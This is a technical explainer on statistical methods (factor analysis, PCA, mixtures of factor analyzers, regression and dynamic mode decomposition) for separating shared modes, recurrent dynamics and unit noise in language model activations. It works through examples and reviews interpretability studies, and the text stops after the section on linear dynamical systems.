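# Separating recurrent dynamics, shared modes and unit noise in language model activations

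## What does it mean to split activations into shared modes, recurrent dynamics and unit noise?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes a long series of vectors, called activations, each of which can hold thousands of numbers. Many of these numbers rise and fall together. Neuroscientists get similar data when they record from many neurons at once, and have developed statistical methods that describe it as a few patterns shared by many units, a rule for how those patterns change from one step to the next, and a remainder specific to each unit. Researchers now also apply these methods to language models.

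People could draw stronger conclusions from the rule than from the other two parts, but it may predict the next step well for different reasons. The network may be computing recurrently, passing a state through the same map again and again. The text may also be orderly. A passage in French tends to stay in French, so activations that depend on the passage persist with it. No published study appears to have fitted all three parts together to a language model and compared the result with the model's known wiring, so the evidence must come from partial tests.

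### The table of activations

Most current language models are transformers, which process every token position through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centers its description of the design on the residual stream, a vector maintained for each token. The stream begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It computes weighted sums of the stream's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and projects the results back into the stream. Each of these intermediate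 numbers is an MLP neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Running a model on a text and recording one layer's activation at every token gives a table with one row per token and one column per unit. A unit is a single coordinate, such as one entry of the residual stream or one MLP neuron. For a text of 2,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the table has about eight million numbers. The rows can also be layers, or passes through a loop. Neuroscientists start from similar data. *The geometry of cognition*, a review of population methods by Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), arranges recordings by neuron, time and experimental condition, and treats the activity of all neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

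Covariance measures how far two columns move together. For units $i$ and $j$ over $T$ rows it is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{t,i}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{t,j}-\bar{x}_j),$$

the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the two units tend to be high in the same rows, negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, and near zero if they show no linear relation. The covariance matrix collects these values for all pairs and has each unit's own variance on its diagonal. When a handful of directions in activation space account for most of the off-diagonal entries, those directions are shared modes: along each of them many units vary together.

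Bayones and colleagues note that low-dimensional structure can come from a circuit's intrinsic dynamics or from the variables the circuit encodes, so finding a shared mode does not show where it came from. In a language model, those variables are properties of the text. A mode that separates French from English would appear in many columns whether or not the network did anything more with it.

Treating variation as "private" to one column assumes that the coordinate axes are not arbitrary. In theory they are, because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In trained models, however, individual coordinates do stand out, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common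 training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

### The three-part model

Two equations express the split:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + B u_t + q_t$$

$$x_t = \mu + W z_t + r_t$$

The vector $x_t$ is the observed activation in row $t$, with perhaps 4,096 entries, and $\mu$ is its mean. The latent state $z_t$ is much shorter, perhaps ten numbers, and the method infers it from the table. The recurrent part is $A z_{t-1}$, in which a fixed matrix $A$ multiplies the previous state to give its contribution to the next. The outside input is $B u_t$, where $u_t$ might be the embedding of the current token. The columns of $W$ are the shared modes, since a change in one entry of $z_t$ moves all the units with weight in the corresponding column. The observation noise $r_t$ is independent from unit to unit, and its variances are the private variances.

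*Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (Shenoy and Kao, 2021) presents the same basic linear dynamical system, without the noise terms, as the simplest model of neural population dynamics. There, $u_t$ stands for signals from other brain areas and the senses.

The process noise $q_t$ carries over into later steps through $A$, unlike $r_t$. Suppose the latent state has a single entry and $A = 0.9$. If $q_t$ raises the state by 1, 0.9 of that increase remains one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps, and it affects every unit that the mode reaches. If $r_t$ raises one unit by 1, that does not affect the next row. With $A = 0$, the units would still vary together within a row, but one row would not help predict the next, apart from any persistence in the input.

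These differences leave separate marks on the covariances. Write $P$ for the covariance of the latent state and $R$ for the diagonal matrix of private variances, and suppose that the inputs and noise at step $t+1$ are uncorrelated with the state at step $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_t) = W P W^\top + R, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_{t+1}, x_t) = W A P W^\top.$$

Private noise adds only to the diagonal of the first matrix and does not affect the second. Factor analysis, which separates shared from private variance at a single moment, uses only the first equation. Learning anything about $A$ also requires the order of the rows.

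The assumption about inputs is strong for language, because the next token depends heavily on what came before. When an analyst leaves the input out of the fitted model, the fit can attribute the input's persistence to $A$. *BRAID*, a paper on modelling neural activity together with behaviour, similarly warns that researchers studying the brain often omit even easily measured inputs, such as sensory stimuli, and may then conflate intrinsic with input-driven dynamics.

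Some features of a fitted model are also arbitrary. Doubling $B$ and halving $u_t$ changes nothing observable, so *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, which infers the inputs along with the dynamics, always analyses the product $Bu_t$. The choice of latent coordinates is arbitrary too. For any invertible matrix $M$, the state $Mz_t$ with dynamics $MAM^{-1}$ and modes $WM^{-1}$ gives exactly the same activations, provided that the input term and process noise are also multiplied by $M$. Single entries of $A$ therefore mean little, but its eigenvalues stay the same, and they give the rates at which patterns grow, decay or rotate from one step to the next.

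### What counts as a time step

The time index $t$ in the equations could stand for more than one thing in a transformer. The term $Az_{t-1}$ describes recurrent computation only if the network applies the same map at every step and uses the result of each step as input to the next.

| Time axis | One step | Same map at each step? | Does one row feed the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | From one layer to the next, at one token | No | Yes |
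| Token positions, fixed text | From one token to the next, at one layer | Yes | No |
| Token positions, generation | From one token to the next, at one layer | Yes | Only through the sampled token |
| Loop iterations | From one pass through a block of layers to the next | Yes | Yes |

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) writes the update from one layer to the next as $x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$. The function $f^{\ell}$ has a superscript because each block has its own weights, and the sequence ends after 6 to about 100 steps. A single $A$ fitted over all layers therefore averages over different maps. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) instead defines a separate local map at each depth, following the last token of a prompt through the model while holding the vectors of all other tokens fixed.

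When the steps run along the tokens, a given layer uses the same weights at every position. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path of the newest token's activation at one layer a "horizontal" trajectory, and the path of one token through the layers a "vertical" one. A step can also span several tokens. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning into sentences and takes the residual stream at each sentence's last token, so each row of the table represents one sentence.

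Loop iterations exist only in models built to have them, such as looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly on its own output. An early relative is the Universal Transformer of 2018, which shares its parameters across layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes how this sharing makes it a recurrent network in depth.

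### What the wiring of a transformer rules out

The "No" in the last column of the table follows from how attention works. In a causal transformer, one whose positions can draw only on themselves and earlier positions, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t+1$ has the form

$$x^{(\ell)}_{t+1} = F_\ell\left(x^{(\ell-1)}_1, \ldots, x^{(\ell-1)}_{t+1}\right).$$

Every term on the right comes from the layer below, and expanding those terms leads to still lower layers and finally to the tokens. The activation $x^{(\ell)}_t$ never appears in this expansion. It affects later positions only from layer $\ell+1$ upwards. Fan and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the architecture, in which no submodule receives its own output. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, call transformers "temporally shallow" for the same reason.

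Suppose a mode at layer 20 tracks whether the text is in French, and a fit across positions gives an $A$ close to 1 for it. Layer 20 computes the mode's value afresh at each position from what the layers below represent about the text, so erasing the mode at position 500 would leave layer 20 at position 501 unchanged. The activations at the two positions agree because they have causes in common. A matrix fitted between successive positions at one layer is therefore a summary of correlations unless an intervention shows that one position affects the next, and no intervention at that layer can show this while the text is fixed.

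Without this path, a transformer can update a stored value only a limited number of times, because each new value sits at least one layer higher than the last. Fan and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model must give the final position of a walker who steps forward, turns left or turns right in a small grid. After training on 10,000 sequences of 100 moves, a standard transformer reached 68% accuracy. A version in which every layer could draw on a memory of all layers at earlier positions reached 100%. This is a toy task, and a transformer might solve it some other way, but the gap is consistent with the limit on updates. Oncescu and colleagues add the path differently. In their design, a layer attends to its own outputs at earlier positions, whereas a standard layer attends to its inputs there. Layer $\ell$ at position $t$ then reaches layer $\ell$ at position $t+1$, so a fitted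 $A$ could in principle describe a real update.

During generation, $x^{(\ell)}_t$ can affect $x^{(\ell)}_{t+1}$ through the choice of the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. A change in $x^{(\ell)}_t$ can shift those probabilities, but it changes $x^{(\ell)}_{t+1}$ only if the sampling procedure draws a different token. Feeding the finished text back to the model as fixed input gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so a table of activations recorded during generation cannot show by itself that this effect occurred.

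Such tables also differ from the equations because each row, the newest activation at one layer, holds only part of the model's state. Jaca and colleagues write generation as a map $H_{t+1} = F(H_t)$, where $H_t$ holds the hidden states of the entire context window, but analyse only the newest hidden state. Farid likewise takes the whole context as the state, which grows with every token. Attention can retrieve information from hundreds of tokens earlier that the previous row does not contain, and a rule from one row to the next has no term for that information.

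### Brains and language models as data

Neuroscientists built these models for circuits they could observe only in part. According to *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, they usually have noisy recordings from a relatively small proportion of the neurons in a region. *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (Gardella, Marre and Mora, 2018) reviews models in which a response can depend on the recorded population's own past activity, on the stimulus, and on latent variables that stand in for unrecorded sources, such as neighbouring neurons. Partial recordings can still be informative. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared modes in visual cortex data.

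The dynamics are harder to identify. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026), the rules that govern neural activity can't be observed directly, and usually neither can the external inputs. Even a model that reconstructs the recorded activity almost perfectly may have the wrong dynamics. If it is free to infer its own inputs, it can reproduce the data without learning any intrinsic dynamics.

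A language model removes most of these obstacles. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that in an artificial network, a researcher can get every neuron's response to any number of stimuli, without recording noise, and has all the connections and their weights. This changes what the symbols in the three-part model stand for. The latent state becomes a compression of fully observed units instead of a substitute for unrecorded ones. The text is known, so researchers don't have to guess $u_t$. $r_t$ can no longer be measurement error, which leaves open what the "noise" is.

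Interventions are much easier in a language model than in a brain. Shenoy and Kao propose learning about $A$ by displacing the neural state and watching how the circuit responds. To displace it along the circuit's natural modes, an experimenter generally has to excite and inhibit individual neurons with millisecond precision, which remains difficult. In a language model, the same displacement only requires adding a vector and rerunning the layers above.

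## How are shared modes separated from unit noise at a single moment?

Methods for separating shared modes from unit noise at a single moment need only the covariance matrix $C$. They fit a few modes that explain why units vary together, and differ mainly in how they treat the remaining variance.

### Three treatments of the leftover variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C$, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. An analyst keeps the first few directions and drops the rest. PCA has no noise model and ranks directions by total variance, so a direction can rank high because many units vary together along it or because a single unit varies a lot.

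Probabilistic PCA and factor analysis both use the equation $x = \mu + Wz + r$ from the three-part model. Here the entries of $z$ are the factors, which are independent and each have variance 1, and the entries of $W$ are the loadings. The latent covariance $P$ is then the identity matrix $I$, and the covariance models are

$$\text{probabilistic PCA:}\quad C = WW^\top + sI, \qquad\qquad \text{factor analysis:}\quad C = WW^\top + R.$$

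In probabilistic PCA, every unit has the same noise variance $s$. Factor analysis keeps a separate private variance for each unit in $R$, and statisticians also call these variances "uniquenesses" (*Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications*, 2023). Ordinary PCA is the limit of probabilistic PCA as $s$ shrinks to zero (*A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models*, 2017). *The curse of isotropy* (2023) points out that using a single $s$ assumes all eigenvalues of $C$ are equal except those associated with the factors.

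That assumption gives probabilistic PCA a closed-form solution, which *σ-PCA* (2023) describes as the PCA solution with the noise removed. The modes are the leading eigenvectors of $C$, the noise variance $s$ is the average of the discarded eigenvalues, and the variance assigned to each mode is its eigenvalue minus $s$.

Factor analysis has no such formula. *Factor Analysis, Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis, Variational Inference, and Variational Autoencoder* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) derives the usual procedure, expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current $W$ and $R$ to estimate which factor values are likely for each row. The second treats those values as data, regresses the units on them to get a new $W$, and puts each unit's residual variance in $R$. The steps repeat until the likelihood of the data stops rising.

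The two noise models generally lead to different modes. *HePPCAT* (2021) states that the subspace found by factor analysis generally differs from the one spanned by the leading principal components, although the two are the same if all units have equal noise.

### An example with three units

Suppose one factor drives three units with loadings $(2, 1, 1)$, and the private variances are $(1, 1, 16)$. The third unit responds to the factor as strongly as the second does but is much noisier. The covariance matrix is

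$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4&2&2\\ 2&1&1\\ 2&1&1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5&2&2\\ 2&2&1\\ 2&1&17 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Private noise affects only the diagonal, so the off-diagonal entries are products of loadings: $C_{12} = w_1w_2$, $C_{13} = w_1w_3$ and $C_{23} = w_2w_3$. Combining them isolates the first loading:

$$w_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}} = \frac{2 \times 2}{1} = 4.$$

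This gives $w_1 = 2$, and the same calculation gives 1 for the other two loadings. Subtracting the squared loadings from the diagonal leaves private variances of 1, 1 and 16, so factor analysis recovers the true values exactly.

PCA does not separate the shared mode from the unit noise. The first principal component is about $(0.17, 0.09, 0.98)$, which mostly follows the noisy third unit. Its cosine with the true shared direction is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same direction. The component accounts for 73% of the total variance, although only 25% of the total variance is shared. Probabilistic PCA with one factor gives the same direction, so it implies a covariance of about 0.2 between the first two units, when the actual value is 2.

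| | PCA | Probabilistic PCA | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance model | None | $WW^\top + sI$ | $WW^\top + R$ |
| Noise variance | Not modelled | Same for every unit | Separate for each unit |
| Fitting | Eigenvectors of $C$ | Closed form | Iterative |
| First direction in the example | (0.17, 0.09, 0.98) | (0.17, 0.09, 0.98) | (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) |

With three units, $C$ has six distinct entries and the model has six unknowns, so the perfect fit of factor analysis here is not evidence that the model is right. With 4,096 units and ten factors, the model can be tested, because about 45,000 free parameters have to account for 8.4 million distinct entries. Small errors in the entries can also produce impossible estimates. If sampling error had made $C_{23}$ equal 0.7, the formula would give $w_1^2 \approx 5.7$, which is more than the first unit's whole variance, so its private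 variance would have to be negative.

### Reading off the factors

Once an analyst has $W$ and $R$, each unit's variance divides into a shared and a private part. The shared fraction for unit $i$ is

$$\frac{(WW^\top)_{ii}}{(WW^\top)_{ii} + R_{ii}},$$

or 80%, 50% and 6% for the three units in the example. A summary over the whole population can hide large differences of this kind.

The factor's value in a particular row has to be inferred. The best estimate under the model is the posterior mean, the average of all factor values weighted by how probable each is given the row:

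$$\hat z = (I + W^\top R^{-1} W)^{-1} W^\top R^{-1}(x - \mu).$$

The term $R^{-1}$ gives noisy units less weight. In the example, the formula becomes $\hat z \approx 0.33x_1 + 0.16x_2 + 0.01x_3$, with each $x_i$ measured from its mean. The second and third units have the same loading, but the second gets 16 times the weight. This estimate captures about 84% of the factor's variance. A score along the first principal component captures only about 11%, and mostly tracks the third unit's noise.

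With two or more factors, the latent coordinates are arbitrary here too, but only up to rotations and reflections, because the factors must be independent with variance 1. For any rotation or reflection matrix $Q$, $WQ$ fits the data exactly as well as $W$, because $(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WW^\top$. The subspace spanned by the columns, $R$ and the shared fractions all stay the same. To name individual factors, an analyst needs an extra convention, such as choosing the rotation that gives each factor a few large loadings and many small ones. Rotating the units instead of the factors generally does change the split between shared variance and unit noise, because $R$ would no longer be diagonal.

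### How many factors?

The methods above assume the number of factors is known, but in practice it has to be estimated from the data. One approach, held-out likelihood, is to fit models with one factor, two factors and so on to some of the rows, compute the probability each model assigns to the remaining rows, and keep the number of factors that gives the highest probability. Extra factors always improve the fit to the rows used for fitting, but a factor that captures only chance correlations worsens predictions for the held-out rows.

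Parallel analysis compares the real table with scrambled copies. Shuffling each column separately keeps each unit's variance but breaks the links between units. The analyst shuffles the table many times, computes the eigenvalues each time, and counts the real eigenvalues that exceed nearly all of their scrambled counterparts.

These procedures can give different answers even with unlimited data, as in the three-unit example, where the true number of factors is one. Held-out likelihood selects one factor under factor analysis but two under probabilistic PCA, because one factor cannot reproduce $C$ with equal noise and two can. The result of parallel analysis depends on how the units are scaled. The eigenvalues of $C$ are about 17.4, 5.6 and 1, against 17, 5 and 2 after scrambling, so parallel analysis keeps two factors. If the analyst first rescales every unit to variance 1, the eigenvalues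 are 1.74, 0.90 and 0.37 against a scrambled value of 1, and it keeps only one. A count of factors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise model and scaling used.

Both procedures also treat rows as independent, but tokens from the same text are not, so it is safer to hold out whole texts than scattered tokens.

A single shared mode can explain much of the correlation between units, but not all of it. In the salamander retina, the overall level of population activity explained about half of the correlations between pairs of neurons, according to the review by Gardella and colleagues. In mouse visual cortex, it predicted correlations better when the neurons were in a synchronized state and predicted very little otherwise.

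Language model activations pose a further problem if they form clusters. Suppose they fell into 1,000 tight groups, one per topic. A single factor model could need up to 999 factors to describe where the groups lie, even if activations varied in only a few ways within each group.

### A separate factor model for each region

A mixture of factor analyzers deals with clusters by fitting many small factor models, each with its own centre. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to the residual streams of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and believe that they were the first to use it on language models. Each activation belongs to one of $K$ components, and an activation from component $k$ has the form

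$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + r, \qquad C_k = W_kW_k^\top + R.$$

The centre $\mu_k$, called the centroid, and the loadings $W_k$ belong to the component. All components share the same $R$. If $\pi_k$ is the fraction of activations that come from component $k$, the probability density of an activation is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal N(x \mid \mu_k, C_k),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the normal density with the given mean and covariance. Component $k$'s share of this sum is the probability that the activation came from it. The posterior mean then gives the activation's position within the component, so the model approximates each activation as a centroid plus an offset, $\mu_k + W_k\hat z_k$.

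Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, using activations from two layers of each language model. They first ran K-means on 4 million activations to get starting centroids. K-means is a clustering algorithm that assigns each point to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats. They set the loadings to random starting values and every private variance to 1. They then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters together, maximizing the likelihood of 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. Starting from K-means centroids gave a higher final likelihood than starting from random centroids or randomly chosen activations.

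Shafran and colleagues gave every component ten factors for simplicity and describe this as a conservative approximation, so ten is not an estimate of how many shared modes a region has. At the largest size, each component has only about 3,000 training activations on average.

The fitted regions range from narrow to broad. One narrow region in Llama contains uses of the token "National". Pushing an activation towards the region's centroid promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association", while separate loadings promote words related to sports leagues and government bodies. A broad region covers film and fiction genres, and its loadings separate fantasy from television and from detective stories.

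Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 50 regions from each of the twelve models to see how common each type was. Adding components produced more narrow regions, though Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 components. The region labels look reliable, since three people and GPT-5-mini agreed perfectly on a sample of 29. Whether a given loading reflects meaning or form is less certain, because the human annotators' agreement on that averaged 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

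Related regions also tend to be close together. Among 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept such as emotion may therefore occupy several regions, with one for happiness and another for surprise.

### Do the regions matter to the model?

A statistical description could fit activations well and still be irrelevant to what the network does with them. Shafran and colleagues tested for this by intervening, and compared the mixture mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common tool for decomposing activations. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

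The first test was localization, which means finding the part of an activation that carries a given variable. It used two tasks. RAVEL concerns facts about an entity, such as its continent, and MCQA concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A method scores well if changing only the part it identified changes the model's answers as predicted. Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM), a supervised procedure, used labels to select the relevant features from the mixture. The supervised baselines were DBM on its own and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which uses labels to search for the best subspace. The table gives accuracy in percent.

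| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
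| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs in all eight comparisons and PCA in seven. For localization, Shafran and colleagues trained separate mixtures on the benchmark's own data instead of using the large models described above. They tried 25 to 250 components of 10 to 50 factors and reported the best combination of settings, which may slightly inflate the results.

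Two further experiments help locate the source of the advantage. In Gemma, using only the centroids left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged but cut accuracy on answer position from 80% to 39%, so the offsets within regions carry information that the centroids lack. A single factor analysis for the whole space matched the mixture on RAVEL, so separate regions add nothing there, but it reached only about 35% on answer position in both models.

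Shafran and colleagues take that second result as support for local models. This interpretation is less convincing because PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, reached 78% and 74% on the same task. The single factor analysis had no more factors than one component of the mixture, so it may have failed because it had too few factors overall.

The second test was steering. Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$, moving it part of the way to the centroid $\mu_k$, and let the model continue the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations fitted the centroid's theme and how fluent they were. In Gemma, the median combined score was about twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Adding components did not consistently help. Prompting the model to discuss the concept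 and ReFT-r1, which learns its steering directions from labelled examples, both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

Steering used only the centroids. The factors and private variances could have contributed only by affecting where training placed the centroids. Shafran and colleagues did not try steering towards plain K-means centroids, so the gain could come from clustering alone.

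### How far plain clustering goes

K-means is the obvious baseline for a mixture, since it has the regions without the factors. An informal experiment by the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim, whose code dates from February 2025, measured how much of the variance in activations it explains. If $c(x)$ is the centre nearest to $x$, the explained fraction is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - c(x) \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

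In two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, K-means with roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance. Better SAEs often explain more than 90%, but they use many features to describe each activation, while K-means uses a single cluster.

High explained variance does not show that the activations form clusters, because clustering can also explain most of the variance in data that has none. For example, cutting a single normal distribution into the four best-chosen intervals and replacing every value with the mean of its interval explains about 88% of the variance. If a few directions dominate the activations, thousands of clusters could explain a similar share by tiling a smooth cloud. The relevant test would be to cluster random data with the same covariance as the activations and compare the explained variance. The mixture's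 neighbouring regions with related themes could likewise be either real clusters or pieces of a smooth cloud.

Adding local directions reduces the error further. *SplInterp* (2025) compared methods on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. An SAE had a lower error than K-means, but K-means with one principal component added inside each cluster had the lowest error of the three. This method resembles the mixture of factor analyzers without its noise model.

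On real activations, Shafran and colleagues found that K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of components. In their figures, the mixture had lower error than the SAE at Llama's layer 8, and at Gemma's layer 18 with 32,000 components, although they write that SAEs had the lower error in every setting. At Llama's layer 8, even K-means had less than a third of the SAE's error, which may point to a problem with that SAE.

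### What the private variances contribute

The diagonal matrix $R$ distinguishes a mixture of factor analyzers from a mixture of probabilistic PCA models. Because of $R$, the mixture gives less weight to units with high private variance when it estimates the factors, as in the three-unit example. $R$ also affects which region the mixture assigns an activation to. K-means uses plain distance, so a few highly variable coordinates can determine which centre is nearest, while the mixture gives those coordinates less weight if their variation is private. Some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out in trained models, so both effects could be large.

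Their size is unknown. Shafran and colleagues introduce $R$ as noise specific to each dimension but do not interpret its fitted values. Their single factor analysis was meant to separate the benefit of the mixture from the benefit of modelling noise. Both models have a diagonal noise term, so comparing them tests only the benefit of the mixture. Testing the benefit of modelling noise would need a mixture with the same noise variance for every unit, and they report none.

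The fitted values also can't be read as the private variance of each unit. Because all components share one $R$, a unit that is noisy in passages of code and quiet in fiction gets a single compromise value. More seriously, $R$ absorbs whatever the factors miss. In the three-unit example, a model with no factors would assign the units private variances of 5, 2 and 17, of which 4, 1 and 1 are shared. The mixtures have ten factors per region, but their error is still roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the error from K-means, which has no factors. Much of the variation within a region therefore lies outside the ten factors. Some of it may be private to single units and some may belong to further shared modes, but the model can only account for either through $R$.

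## How are dynamics estimated from a sequence of activations?

Methods for estimating dynamics use the order of the rows, which factor analysis ignores. These methods range from a single regression to a recurrent network trained on the activations. The equations below use activations with their mean subtracted, so $\mu$ drops out.

### Regression on the previous activation

The simplest method predicts each activation from the one before:

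$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Here $A$ has one row and one column per unit, and $e_t$ is the prediction error. This model is a first-order vector autoregression. Least squares chooses the $A$ with the smallest total squared error. If the covariance matrix $C$ from before is invertible, this $A$ is $\hat A = C_1 C^{-1}$, where $C_1 = \mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t-1})$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the predicted change in unit $i$ when unit $j$ is higher by 1 at the previous step and the other units are the same.

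With 4,096 units, $A$ has 16.8 million entries. A text of 2,000 tokens gives 1,999 pairs of successive activations, or 8.2 million numbers to predict. Infinitely many matrices therefore fit the text perfectly, and a perfect fit would exist even if the activations were shuffled. *High dimensional VAR with low rank transition* (Alquier, Bertin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by limiting the rank of $A$. A matrix of rank ten is the product of two thin matrices, with about 82,000 entries in total here. Alquier, Bertin and colleagues recommend this method for series that are highly correlated or depend on a few hidden factors, and they aim for better predictions rather than interpretable factors.

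Noise in the activations causes a different error by making the state appear to decay too quickly. Suppose one unit equals a latent state plus private noise, each with variance 1, and the state follows $A = 0.9$. The unit's variance is 2, but its covariance with its own previous value is only 0.9, because the noise is independent across steps. Regression therefore gives $0.9/2 = 0.45$. A disturbance to the state takes almost seven steps to shrink by half, but the fitted value implies that it takes less than one.

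### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the same regression within a few directions, followed by an eigenvalue calculation. It comes from fluid mechanics, and Brunton, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition*, adapted it to recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain. The procedure has four steps:

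1. Put activations 1 to $T-1$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and activations 2 to $T$ as the columns of $X'$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $X$ and keep the $k$ largest singular values, so that $X \approx U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are patterns across units, $\Sigma$ holds their sizes, and the columns of $V$ hold their courses over time.
3. Fit the map between successive activations in terms of those patterns: $\tilde A = U^\top X' V \Sigma^{-1}$. This matrix is only $k \times k$.
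4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $w_i$ of $\tilde A$. Each eigenvector gives a mode across all units, $\phi_i = X' V \Sigma^{-1} w_i$.

The method outputs modes $\phi_i$, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and approximates the activations as $x_t \approx \sum_i b_i \lambda_i^{t-1}\phi_i$, where the weights $b_i$ are chosen so that the sum at $t=1$ matches the first activation.

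An eigenvalue's size is the factor by which its mode grows or shrinks at each step. At a size of 0.9, the mode halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.9 \approx 6.6$ steps, and at 0.99 it halves in about 69. If the size is above 1, the mode grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a state that rotates within a plane by the eigenvalue's angle at each step. With a size of 0.9 and an angle of 30°, the state makes a full turn in 12 steps and shrinks to 28% of its starting length in that time.

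The results depend on $k$, the number of singular values kept. Brunton and colleagues kept enough to cover 95% of the variance, which gave 40 modes for 300-millisecond windows from around 100 electrodes. They warn that the modes from a truncated fit are not a subset of those from the full fit and can differ considerably from them. As in PCA, a single noisy unit can displace a weaker shared mode in step 2. DMD has no separate term for noise, so private noise tends to shrink its eigenvalues, just as it shrank the regression coefficient.

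A single activation may not contain enough information to predict the next. Suppose one unit follows a cosine wave with a period of 12 steps. At the value 0.5 the wave could be rising or falling, so no single multiplier predicts its next value. Two successive values do, because

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(30°)\,x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

Stacking each activation with the ones that follow it, called delay copies, adds this information to $X$. DMD on pairs of successive values then recovers the correct rotation, with two eigenvalues of size 1 at angles of ±30°.

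Brunton and colleagues needed delay copies because DMD cannot produce more modes than there are channels, and they had fewer electrodes than time points. *Fast, accurate, and interpretable decoding of electrocorticographic signals using dynamic mode decomposition* (2023) uses them for the same reason. In both papers the stacked matrix has more rows than columns, so without truncation the map can generally reproduce a window exactly, regardless of what produced the data. Language model activations often have more units than tokens already, so delay copies are mainly a way to include earlier tokens, and they make the fit even more flexible.

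### Linear dynamical systems

A linear dynamical system, the three-part model introduced at the start, has separate terms for process noise $q_t$ and observation noise $r_t$: $z_t = A z_{t-1} + B u_t + q_t$ and $x_t = W z_t + r_t$. The process noise has covariance $Q$, and the observation noise has covariance $R$, which must be diagonal to represent private variance. *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models* (Roweis and Ghahramani, 1999) shows that factor analysis is the special case with $A = 0$ and no input.

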